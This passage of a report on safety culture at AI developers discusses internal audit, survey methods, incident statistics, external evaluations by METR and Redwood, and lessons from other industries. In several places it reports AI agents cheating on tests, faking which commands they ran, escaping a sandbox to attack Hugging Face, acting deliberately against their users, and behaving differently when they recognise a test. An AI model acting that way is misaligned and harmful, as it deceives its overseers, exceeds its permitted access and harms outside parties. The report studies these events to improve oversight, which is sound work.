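Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. British law protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety, which helps staff at Google DeepMind in London. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also covers contractors, and it allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is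 imminent. But it offers limited protection to the many safety researchers who work in California.

These laws mostly help people after they have lost their jobs. Even a researcher who wins in court may spend years on the case, and by then the developer will have gone ahead with the model. A safety officer who can stop the work, or reach someone who can, does not need to become a whistleblower.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

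Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed that developers adopt the "three lines of defence", an arrangement used by banks and other large companies. The first line is the people who build and run the models, who are responsible for managing the risks they create. The second is risk specialists, who set methods, give advice and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing their job and reports to the board.

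At OpenAI the researchers running the hacking test would be in the first line, and the safety and security staff who respond to alerts would be in the second. An internal auditor would not have been on call on 27 June, but could have picked 20 recent alerts at random, read the logs, and asked why staff had let each test continue and when anybody had last checked the sandboxes. The auditor would have reported the answers to directors without going through the executives who wanted the tests to move quickly.

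In a 2023 paper, Schuett argues that an internal audit team at an AI developer could find risk management practices that do not work, give the board more accurate information, and receive employees' concerns. The last function is relevant to the dispute at OpenAI because an employee who distrusts management could go to the auditors without leaving the company or breaking a confidentiality rule.

Internal auditors have sometimes succeeded against powerful opponents. In 2002 auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting. The finance chief, who was behind the fraud, asked Cooper to put off the audit. She took the matter to the board's audit committee instead, and he lost his job. Cooper could bypass him because she had a recognised route to the directors.

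Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well the three lines work, and that an audit team could become too close to the managers it should check. Many banks had a version of this arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis and still lost enormous sums. Auditors are also used to subjects with settled standards, such as accounting, but there is no agreed standard yet for properly securing a test of a hacking agent. An auditor who does not understand the system will tend to check only that the paperwork is complete, which is what went wrong with the Navy's risk plans in Japan.

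Some developers already have parts of this. About once a year, Anthropic pays a third party to review whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were good. Outside evaluators such as METR can judge that better, but they see only what the company chooses to show them and can publish only what it allows. An internal audit team could have permanent access to everything, but it would be on the company's payroll. To keep the team independent, the board rather than the chief executive would have to appoint its head, set its budget and approve any dismissal of its staff. Even then, the auditors could only report what they found, and the directors would have to be willing to stop a training run because of it.

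## How safety culture is measured, in industry and at AI developers

Organisations mostly measure safety culture with questionnaires, interviews and observation, maturity scales, and counts of problems such as overdue repairs or accidents. AI developers and the people who monitor them have started to use rough versions of all of these.

### How a climate survey works

Suppose the chemical plant wants to know what its crews think about shortcuts. It gives everyone a list of statements and asks them to mark each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The list might include these:

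- My supervisor sticks to the safety rules even when we are behind schedule.
- People here sometimes have to skip steps to finish on time.
- I could stop a job I thought was unsafe without getting into trouble.
- When someone admits a mistake, managers want to know how it happened.

The first statement resembles one in the questionnaire Zohar and Luria used. It is more useful than "safety is important at this company", because nearly everyone would agree with that. A good item describes a conflict between safety and something else, and respondents say which takes priority.

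To score the survey, an analyst first reverses the answers to statements for which agreement is a bad sign, so that a 5 on skipping steps becomes a 1. The analyst then averages each person's answers to get a score, and averages those scores within each crew.

A crew's average describes its climate only if the members roughly agree. If the five people on the day crew answer the first statement with 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the five on the night crew answer with 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, both crews average 2. The day crew shares a low opinion of its supervisor, but one member of the night crew has a much higher opinion than the rest, perhaps because of a different experience or a friendship with the supervisor.

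Researchers usually measure agreement within a crew with a statistic called r<sub>wg</sub>, which is 1 minus the variance of the crew's answers divided by the variance that random answers would have. On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. The day crew's answers have a variance of 0.5, so its score is 0.75, above the conventional minimum of 0.7. The night crew's answers have a variance of 3, so its score is −0.5, which researchers treat as no agreement. A high score does not prove that the answers are honest, because everyone in a frightened crew may mark 4.

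The analyst also has to check that crews differ by more than chance. The usual measure is the share of the variation in answers that depends on which crew people belong to. If that share is 15%, the average of ten people's answers has a reliability of about 0.64, on a scale where 1 means no random error, and the average of 30 people's answers has a reliability of about 0.84. Rankings of small teams are therefore mostly unreliable. Many companies also hide the results of very small teams to protect anonymity. At an AI developer, this could hide the answers of the safety staff, whose opinion matters most.

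### Interviews, observation and maturity ladders

An interviewer can ask when somebody last stopped a job and what happened to that person afterwards, then check the names and dates in the answer against the log and other people's memories. An observer can sit in planning meetings and see whether the safety officer's objections ever change the plan. These methods get closer to the assumptions that people rarely put into words, but they are expensive, cover few people and depend heavily on the observer's judgement. Staff may behave better while someone is watching, though this is hard to keep up for three months.

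Some assessors use their findings to place an organisation on a scale. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they treat bad news. In a pathological organisation, leaders punish people who report bad news. In a bureaucratic one, they may ignore it unless it arrives through the proper channel, and in a generative one, they train people to report it. In 2006 Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Patrick Hudson published a five-level version based on interviews with 26 oil and gas executives. The examples in the table apply their levels to the chemical plant.

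| Rung | How managers might respond to shortened pressure tests |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Tell the crew not to get caught |
| Reactive | Do nothing until a unit leaks, then act firmly |
| Calculative | Collect a signed form for every test and count the forms |
| Proactive | Look for nights when the crew will be short of time, and change the schedule |
| Generative | Hear about the problem from the crew, who expect help with it |

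The ladder gives managers a vocabulary for discussing their workplace, and most people can recognise an employer in one of its rungs. But the descriptions came from what executives believed about good and bad companies, and nobody derived the order of the rungs from accident rates. Managers also have an obvious incentive to rate their own company generously. A company can also fit several rungs at once. For example, OpenAI took a compromised server offline within hours on 5 July 2026, eight days after its staff had let a test continue despite an alert about the same agents.

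### Overdue actions

Companies also keep records that can indicate their priorities before anyone gets hurt, such as records of overdue safety repairs, missed inspections, and exceptions still in use after their end date. The share of expired certifications among the Navy's crews in Japan was an indicator of this kind, and it showed that something was wrong without a survey of how sailors felt about their leaders.

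Such indicators can become misleading when managers earn bonuses for them. The easiest way to reduce a backlog is to close items without fixing anything, and the next easiest is to move their due dates. A reliable count would therefore use the original due dates, and someone would inspect a sample of the repairs listed as finished. A company that searches hard for problems will also have a longer list, so the age of the items is usually more informative than their number.

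### A favourable survey before the Snorre blowout

On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well under Snorre A, an oil and gas platform that Statoil operated off Norway, and rose through the seabed around the platform. More than 200 people were on board. Most left by helicopter, and those who stayed brought the well under control by pumping in heavy drilling fluid. The gas never ignited and nobody died, but Norway's petroleum regulator counted the incident among the most serious in the country's offshore history. It found that people had not followed procedures, had assessed risks poorly and had worked without proper barriers in the well, and that managers had not been involved enough.

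The safety researcher Stian Antonsen later compared this inquiry with a safety culture survey of the same platform, Snorre A, from before the blowout. The workers' favourable answers had suggested a well-run platform, whereas the inquiry made its failings seem obvious.

The inquiry's investigators may have exaggerated because they had hindsight, but the survey probably missed something important. Where deviating from the rules has become normal, workers can sincerely say that they follow them, so a questionnaire may miss the problem. Antonsen doubted that surveys could predict which organisations were heading for a major accident.

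An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. The refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, although three workers died in accidents that year. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from large accidents.

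The refinery's managers had received a much better warning two months before the explosion. Consultants from the Telos Group had collected about 1,100 questionnaires and held more than 100 interviews. Workers told them that production and budgets came before anything else, and many were afraid of dying at work. The survey worked at Texas City because the workers knew they were in danger and the interviewers let them explain why. The Snorre workers apparently did not think they had much to report. Both cases are well known only because something went badly wrong afterwards, so they cannot show how often survey results are wrong.

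### Why better units can report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. The units whose nurses rated their managers and colleagues highest had the most detected errors, although she had expected well-led teams to make fewer. The highest rate of detected errors was about ten times the lowest.

Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results spent time in each unit and ranked the units by how openly staff discussed errors. The ranking closely matched the detected error rates. Nurses in the most open units regarded errors as normal and worth reporting, while those in the most closed units expected to get into trouble.

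The study covered only eight units and could not establish how many errors each one really made. Some of the open units may have made more errors as well as reported more. Even so, the study is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on self-reported mistakes, including the rankings of AI developers by incident count that journalists would like to compile. The number of mistakes people report depends on the safety climate that the count is supposed to measure, as it did at the construction companies that left injuries out of their logs.

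### What three clean years are worth

Serious accidents are harder to hide than medication errors, but they are too rare to use for comparing companies. Suppose company A averages 0.1 serious incidents a year and company B averages 0.2. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none over a period is e<sup>−rate × years</sup>. Over three years, that is e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 74%, for company A and e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 55%, for company B. Company B will therefore probably have no serious incidents in those three years, even though its rate is twice as high.

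An outsider who started with no idea whether a company was the safe kind or the dangerous kind would be only 57% confident that it was safe after three years without a serious incident. They would need about 29 such years to become 95% confident from the record alone. Even a company that averages one serious incident a year has a 5% chance of going three years without one. AI developers change their models every few months, so the risk will not stay steady long enough to do this calculation properly.

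Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so they give better statistics. If each company has 50 near misses for every serious incident, A will have about 15 in three years and B about 30. That difference would be quite unlikely to arise by chance, as long as both companies notice and record the same share of their near misses.

An AI developer's published count of violations can rise even as the company becomes safer. Suppose its agents break out of their permitted limits 40 times in a year and its monitoring catches a quarter of these cases, so the company records 10. If its monitoring catches half the next year, it records 20 with no change in how the agents behave. If it also prevents a quarter of the violations, 30 take place and it records 15. Its count has then risen by half, although it prevents more violations and catches a larger share of those that occur.

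The solution is to measure detection separately. If testers secretly stage 20 violations and the monitoring catches five, it probably catches about a quarter of similar real ones, so ten recorded cases suggest about 40 in all. This estimate is rough with only 20 trials, and it assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as staged ones. The estimate also has to account for how many hours the developer's agents work, because doubling those hours should produce about twice as many violations at the same level of care.

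### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains the most detailed official description of a good safety culture at an AI developer. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

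The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that a board committee or other independent body should oversee risk management, and that the executives who run research and products should be responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not also run research or products, should support and monitor those executives. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, should check on the board's behalf whether the whole system works. Management must also make sure that all these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division of responsibility is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett proposed.

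The chapter then asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of how to recognise one. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, people use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and are familiar with the framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter expects this culture in addition to formal structures.

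These are sensible things to look for, but they are not a measurement. The chapter sets no survey questions, minimum response rate or passing score, and it does not require companies to publish the results. The survey is also one of several examples, so a company could presumably rely on others instead. Knowing the framework is a weak test of culture, since the shuttle programme had a poor safety culture even though its managers knew their agency's procedures very well.

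Signatories also have to report serious incidents. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. It later has to add an analysis of the root cause and any relevant patterns, which may include data on near misses. Because the five days start only when the company finds out, a developer with weak monitoring will have fewer incidents to report and more time before it has to report them. The analysis the chapter describes concerns the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed, and would not necessarily reveal that executives had turned down a request for better monitoring.

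### What report cards and headcounts can see

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to compare developers from the outside. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and companies' voluntary answers to a questionnaire.

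| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index is useful for finding out which companies have published policies at all, and an F for governance is probably fair for a company that discloses almost nothing. The index can also embarrass a company into explaining itself. But governance accounts for only four of the 37 indicators, and outside experts can mostly grade only what a company has written down. They see little of how much priority the company gives safety in practice, such as when a deadline approaches. An open company whose staff ignored its policies could therefore score better than a secretive one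 whose staff were careful.

OpenAI led the risk assessment category, which the institute attributed to its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. In the same month, its agents escaped from one of those tests and broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers were not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI did run many tests, but they could not have learned from public documents that two employees had warned executives about how the company monitored those tests.

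Headcounts seem more objective. A Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint reprinted in 2026 estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked full time on safety. The companies had declined to supply figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources.

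OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all objected that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that its figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work mainly on reducing risks. This may be true, since people who do sensitive work often have vague job titles and sparse profiles. Glass.ai tried to allow for this by counting some people with generic titles, but it also counted temporary fellows and participants in schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, which would raise the figure.

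Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, they would still make up only about 7% of employees. But nobody knows what the right share is, and the share doesn't measure their power to stop things. Ten engineers who can hold up a release may do more good than 100 who write reports. The companies could settle the dispute over numbers by publishing how many people spend most of their time on safety, using the same definition each year. Their refusal to do so is weak evidence about their openness, and weaker evidence about their priorities.

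Resignations attract more attention than headcounts. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in a note that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI early that year, warned that the company was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. Employees like these know things that reviewers do not, and they usually give up a lot of money to leave.

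Some safety staff will leave whatever a company's safety culture is like, so departures alone are an imperfect measure of it. If 15% of staff leave each year, a safety team of 40 will lose six, and one departure is enough for a news article. People who leave unhappy speak out more than those who leave content, and people who stay may be satisfied or afraid. A better measure would compare how often safety staff and other researchers with similar experience leave, and have someone outside the company interview everyone in both groups. Companies have the data for the comparison but have not published it.

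Incident counts have the same problems as the hospital study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are good evidence that the problem affects more than one company, but they can't be used to rank the companies.

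Companies also still choose much of what they disclose. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained after the Hugging Face breach that reporting such incidents was voluntary. California's SB 53 does require developers to report some critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines such incidents narrowly.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders who can read internal records should learn more than those who search LinkedIn. After the breach, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the agents' logs, but only in its San Francisco offices. It invited them for two days, then asked them back twice to deal with open questions, for a total of six days, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said the team did not understand some of the most important things, such as how the agents had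 organised themselves, until the last day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers could investigate under their agreement with OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, with the agents' unedited reasoning. They could examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how badly the agents had compromised its systems, or how good the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were. The researchers took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

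The three researchers had far more text than they could read, so they had AI models analyse it, including models similar to the ones under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the Times that the analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed its conclusions. The researchers knew this and checked some of the analysis, but could not check all of it in six days.

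The outside researchers still found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents had practised making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI's account covered a longer period but in less depth. Without the researchers' work, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI for this information.

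However, the investigation provides almost no evidence about safety culture, because OpenAI did not let the researchers address the subject. They could study the agents' reasoning during the week of the attack, but not what staff were thinking in May and June. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the inquiry covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of what had happened. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their work depends on good relationships with companies. That is a reason to be careful with conclusions that favour OpenAI, though the findings about its agents were unflattering.

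In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. METR's *Updates* lists both exercises. They come closer to a real measurement, because the testers know what they did and can check whether the monitoring caught it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

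METR had much more time at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

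METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's public statements matched its private information, though it did not assess safety culture. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The review agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders working only from the public report could not have established either point with much confidence.

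Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's reason is respectable, because publishing ways to speed up progress would make the danger worse, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason.

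The terms had one useful protection, which was that METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a continuing arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its practices, and they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

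Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does, and could presumably end the arrangement if it disliked their criticism. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews matter more for studying safety culture than access to the models does, because people are unlikely to describe a boss's bad decision with someone from the communications department present.

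METR has also shown why an evaluator should examine how a company conducts its own surveys. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey's problems included its sample size, its framing and a lack of detail in its questions. A survey about speaking up could easily have the same faults, and outsiders could not detect them if the company published only a favourable percentage.

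### Proposals for audits and investigations

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of the whole company, including its governance records and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and periodically assess slow-changing things such as safety culture in depth, with extra reviews after a serious incident or major release.

They also suggest four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much to trust an audit. The first matches the best audits AI companies allow today. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. A company that has passed a first-level audit may be tempted to advertise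 it as a fourth-level one.

The proposal would stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, as Boeing's managers allegedly did with inspectors. It would also create a body to check the auditors themselves. Its weakest point is probably who pays the auditors. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but does not settle on one. The paper also warns that audits could turn into box-ticking, which is likely wherever auditors assess something as vague as culture against a fixed checklist.

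A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR published a separate proposal for investigating incidents. As The Decoder describes it, developers would log cases in which agents misbehave, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days at OpenAI.

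Most of METR's questions are about the model, such as what drove its behaviour and which stage of training encouraged it. An investigation into safety culture would also have to ask who first saw the problem, whom they told, what deadline they were working to and who decided to carry on. The Columbia investigators could answer these questions because they had NASA's e-mails and meeting records. A company is likely to resist handing over such records more strongly than transcripts of its agents, because the records can end careers and cause the company to lose lawsuits.

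### Measures that would be hard to fake

The most useful measures would come from records that a company creates in its ordinary work, with outsiders choosing which ones to look at.

| Measure | How outsiders would collect it | How a company might still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staged violations that the company catches, and how long it takes to stop them | Testers stage them on dates that only they and a board member know | Tune its monitoring to the testers' usual tricks |
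| What staff did about past alerts | An auditor draws a random sample from the full log and interviews the people on duty | Keep awkward alerts out of the log |
| Age of unfinished safety fixes | An auditor counts from the original due date and tests some of the finished ones | Never record the problem |
| What happened to safety objections | An auditor asks safety staff in private, then compares their answers with managers' records | Discourage staff from objecting |
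| Computing power that safety teams used, against what leaders promised | An auditor reads the usage records | Relabel ordinary research as safety work |

Each measure helps to check another. If testers stage ten violations and monitoring catches six, an auditor who finds only four of those six in the alert log knows that the log is incomplete. If safety staff remember 12 objections and their managers have records of three, the difference suggests that some objections went unrecorded, even if some of them were mistaken.

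A staff survey is easier to manipulate, because managers can hint at the answers they want. It is still useful if an outside body asks staff at every developer the same questions, includes people who left in the past year and publishes the response rates. Suppose 80% of the safety staff at one company believed they could stop a test without harming their careers, and 40% at another. An auditor would then have reason to read the second company's alert log first, although the difference would not prove that the company was more dangerous.

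## Where comparisons with the armed forces and industry hold and where they fail

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 of its major model launches. He wanted leading AI companies to copy the nuclear and aviation industries, which plan slowly and rely on "layers of redundancy" (quoted in People Matters) so that an occasional human error does not lead to disaster. Most of what researchers know about safety culture comes from such industries, and much of it may not apply to a company that trains AI models.

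### The case for borrowing

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as wanting "something much closer to perfection the first time".

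Robinson's best example happened after OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face breach. A model in training got past the restrictions on internet access, and the monitoring system raised an alert but did not shut the model down. Somebody stopped the training by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to a Chinese translation of the essay in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. Under OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts, dangerous work was supposed to stop within about an hour. Reactor designers expect automatic shutdowns to fail sometimes, so they usually provide a second, independent way to stop the reaction. Robinson says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping reactors or aircraft safe.

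Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his call for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also said that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had recently cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, after the model did poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception, Voice of Sikkim reported. Giving up a launch is expensive, so the cancellation is some evidence for OpenAI's claim. But the reply did not address Robinson's complaint that the company lacked people who had learned safety elsewhere, and a company can cancel a model that fails its tests while still relying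 on trial and error for problems the tests miss.

Dietterich had argued more broadly for borrowing in 2018, saying that an AI system and the people around it should together form a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where those people cannot achieve this. At 15 public events, face recognition helped police in South Wales catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also gave 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thought the same technology did not belong in police body cameras, because an officer confronting someone who may be armed cannot check each alarm before acting on it, as officers at a desk can. By Dietterich's standard, OpenAI should not have run its hacking test in July with the models' safeguards off, because nobody was watching closely enough to notice an escape.

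Kroll and colleagues point out that technology companies also have their own safety tradition, site reliability engineering, which is practised by the engineers who keep large websites running. The company decides in advance how much failure it will accept. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up this "error budget", the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually override the delay, but the engineers' culture deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

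The error budget works partly because outages cost the company money and happen often enough to count. A sandbox escape may cost a developer very little if no outsider finds out, and no sensible company would set an acceptable number of attacks on hospitals. But a developer could set a budget for earlier warning signs, such as unexplained network connections, and stop testing when that budget is used up.

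Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as something a company can install. A good culture can make it acceptable for a junior engineer to object to a launch, but the objection stops the launch only if leaders have already decided to accept the loss. In experiments, people who play devil's advocate have little effect when everyone knows they are playing a role. A developer that hired a retired reactor inspector to sit in on launch meetings might therefore gain very little.

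### Why borrowed methods might fail

David Manheim, who studies the risks of AI, agrees that safety culture matters but expects developers to have trouble building one. In a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, he argued that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks. People who study AI disagree about them. Robinson mainly fears that humans will lose control of AI, whereas Kroll and colleagues think speculation about future systems distracts from the harms existing ones already cause.

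Manheim also points out that other industries maintain their safety cultures through routines, such as checklists and drills, that remind people of the danger every day. Many of the worst risks from AI are rare, lie in the future or would mostly affect other people, so he doubts that routines can maintain a safety culture at an AI developer. AI companies also inherited a habit of openness from universities and a habit of haste from start-ups, and cultures are hard to change once formed.

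Some people who worry about advanced AI have argued online that safety methods borrowed from other fields could do harm. They reason that a checklist can be expected to help in aviation and medicine because those fields are well understood. AI research is not, so staff would see the checklist as a pointless ritual and start ignoring it, which would teach them that ignoring safety rules is normal. The US Army's false training reports suggest that this fear is realistic.

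Medicine borrowed checklists from aviation, with mixed results. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short checklist. When the Canadian province of Ontario told all its hospitals to use one, David Urbach and colleagues compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after, and found that they fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been chance. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, and some of their staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Haynes's study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no control group.

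Scientists can't discover a better training method by following a checklist, but many of the failures in July 2026 happened in the routine work around the research. Before a hacking test, somebody can confirm that the test machines have no route to the internet, that the monitoring is on, and that the person on call knows when to stop the test. Biologists' research is also unpredictable, but they follow fixed rules about airlocks, protective clothing and waste.

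The table compares a leading AI developer with two of the workplaces that the Berkeley researchers studied.

| | Nuclear plant | Aircraft carrier | Leading AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a design stays in use | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Whom an accident hurts first | Staff and neighbours | The crew | Usually outsiders |
| Whether the work can stop safely | Yes, but the fuel still needs cooling | Not while aircraft are in the air | Almost always, before release |
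| How staff prepare for trouble | Simulators | Constant flying and drills | Staged failures and tests, which models may recognise |
| Who can forbid the work | A licensing regulator | Senior commanders | Mostly the company's own leaders |

### When nobody fully understands the hazard

An AI developer cannot copy the detailed operating procedures of a nuclear plant, which depend on decades of physics and experience. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get if a pump fails and write a procedure for it, but nobody can calculate from a model's design whether it will try to leave a sandbox.

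Other industries have managed hazards they could not predict. Drug companies often do not know what side effects a new drug will have, so they test it on a few volunteers, then on more people, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* recommends borrowing from this system and others, and calls it ahistorical to treat AI as an outlier. The US Navy's reactor programme was also strict when its technology was new, running a full-size prototype of its first submarine reactor on land before the submarine went to sea.

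These examples favour rules about containment and gradual exposure, which do not require anyone to know exactly what the hazard will do. But AI agents, unlike viruses, can search for ways around their containment. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within hours of the company's repairs, and containment that holds for one model may fail for a more capable one. Computer security, where people defend systems against intelligent opponents, is a closer parallel here than nuclear engineering. Robinson's second demand is for a science of how models behave when nobody is looking, and no other industry already has such a science.

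### Practice, feedback and who gets hurt

An aircraft carrier's crew may launch and recover dozens of aircraft in a day, and a pilot who lands badly hears about it within minutes. AI developers have never experienced the catastrophes they most want to prevent, and they have had too few serious accidents to learn from statistically. But they have many smaller failures, such as agents that use a password without authorization. If somebody notices and investigates these failures, they provide more feedback than a nuclear plant gets from real emergencies.

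Nuclear operators rarely face emergencies, so they practise on simulators. Kroll and colleagues describe similar methods that software companies could use more widely. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the possible reasons, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. In chaos engineering, staff deliberately break parts of a working system to see whether it recovers. OpenAI could, for example, have secretly switched off an automatic shutdown and timed how long staff took to stop a harmless test by hand.

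Drills are less informative about the models themselves. Robinson warned that models are getting better at recognising tests and might behave differently outside them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. Reactor operators also know when they are in a simulator, but a reactor's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. Developers can therefore borrow drills for their staff and equipment with some confidence, but should be much less confident that a model that behaves well in a drill will also do so in real use.

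The people who take shortcuts at an AI developer are also unlikely to be the first victims. Arthur Holland risked his own life when he flew his B-52 too low, and Hyman Rickover, who created the Navy's reactor programme, went on the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear submarine built under him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, however, did not endanger anyone at OpenAI. The worst outcomes people fear from AI would harm its developers too, but that danger is too remote to affect how somebody feels about skipping a check.

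Personal danger is a less reliable protection than it seems. It did not restrain Holland. In 2014 dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had used an unproven method to kill the bacteria before sending samples to colleagues. The people who design aircraft and reactors usually do not suffer when these fail, so other industries have long needed substitutes for personal risk, such as lawsuits, fines and inspectors, and AI developers need them even more.

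### Self-policing without a strong regulator

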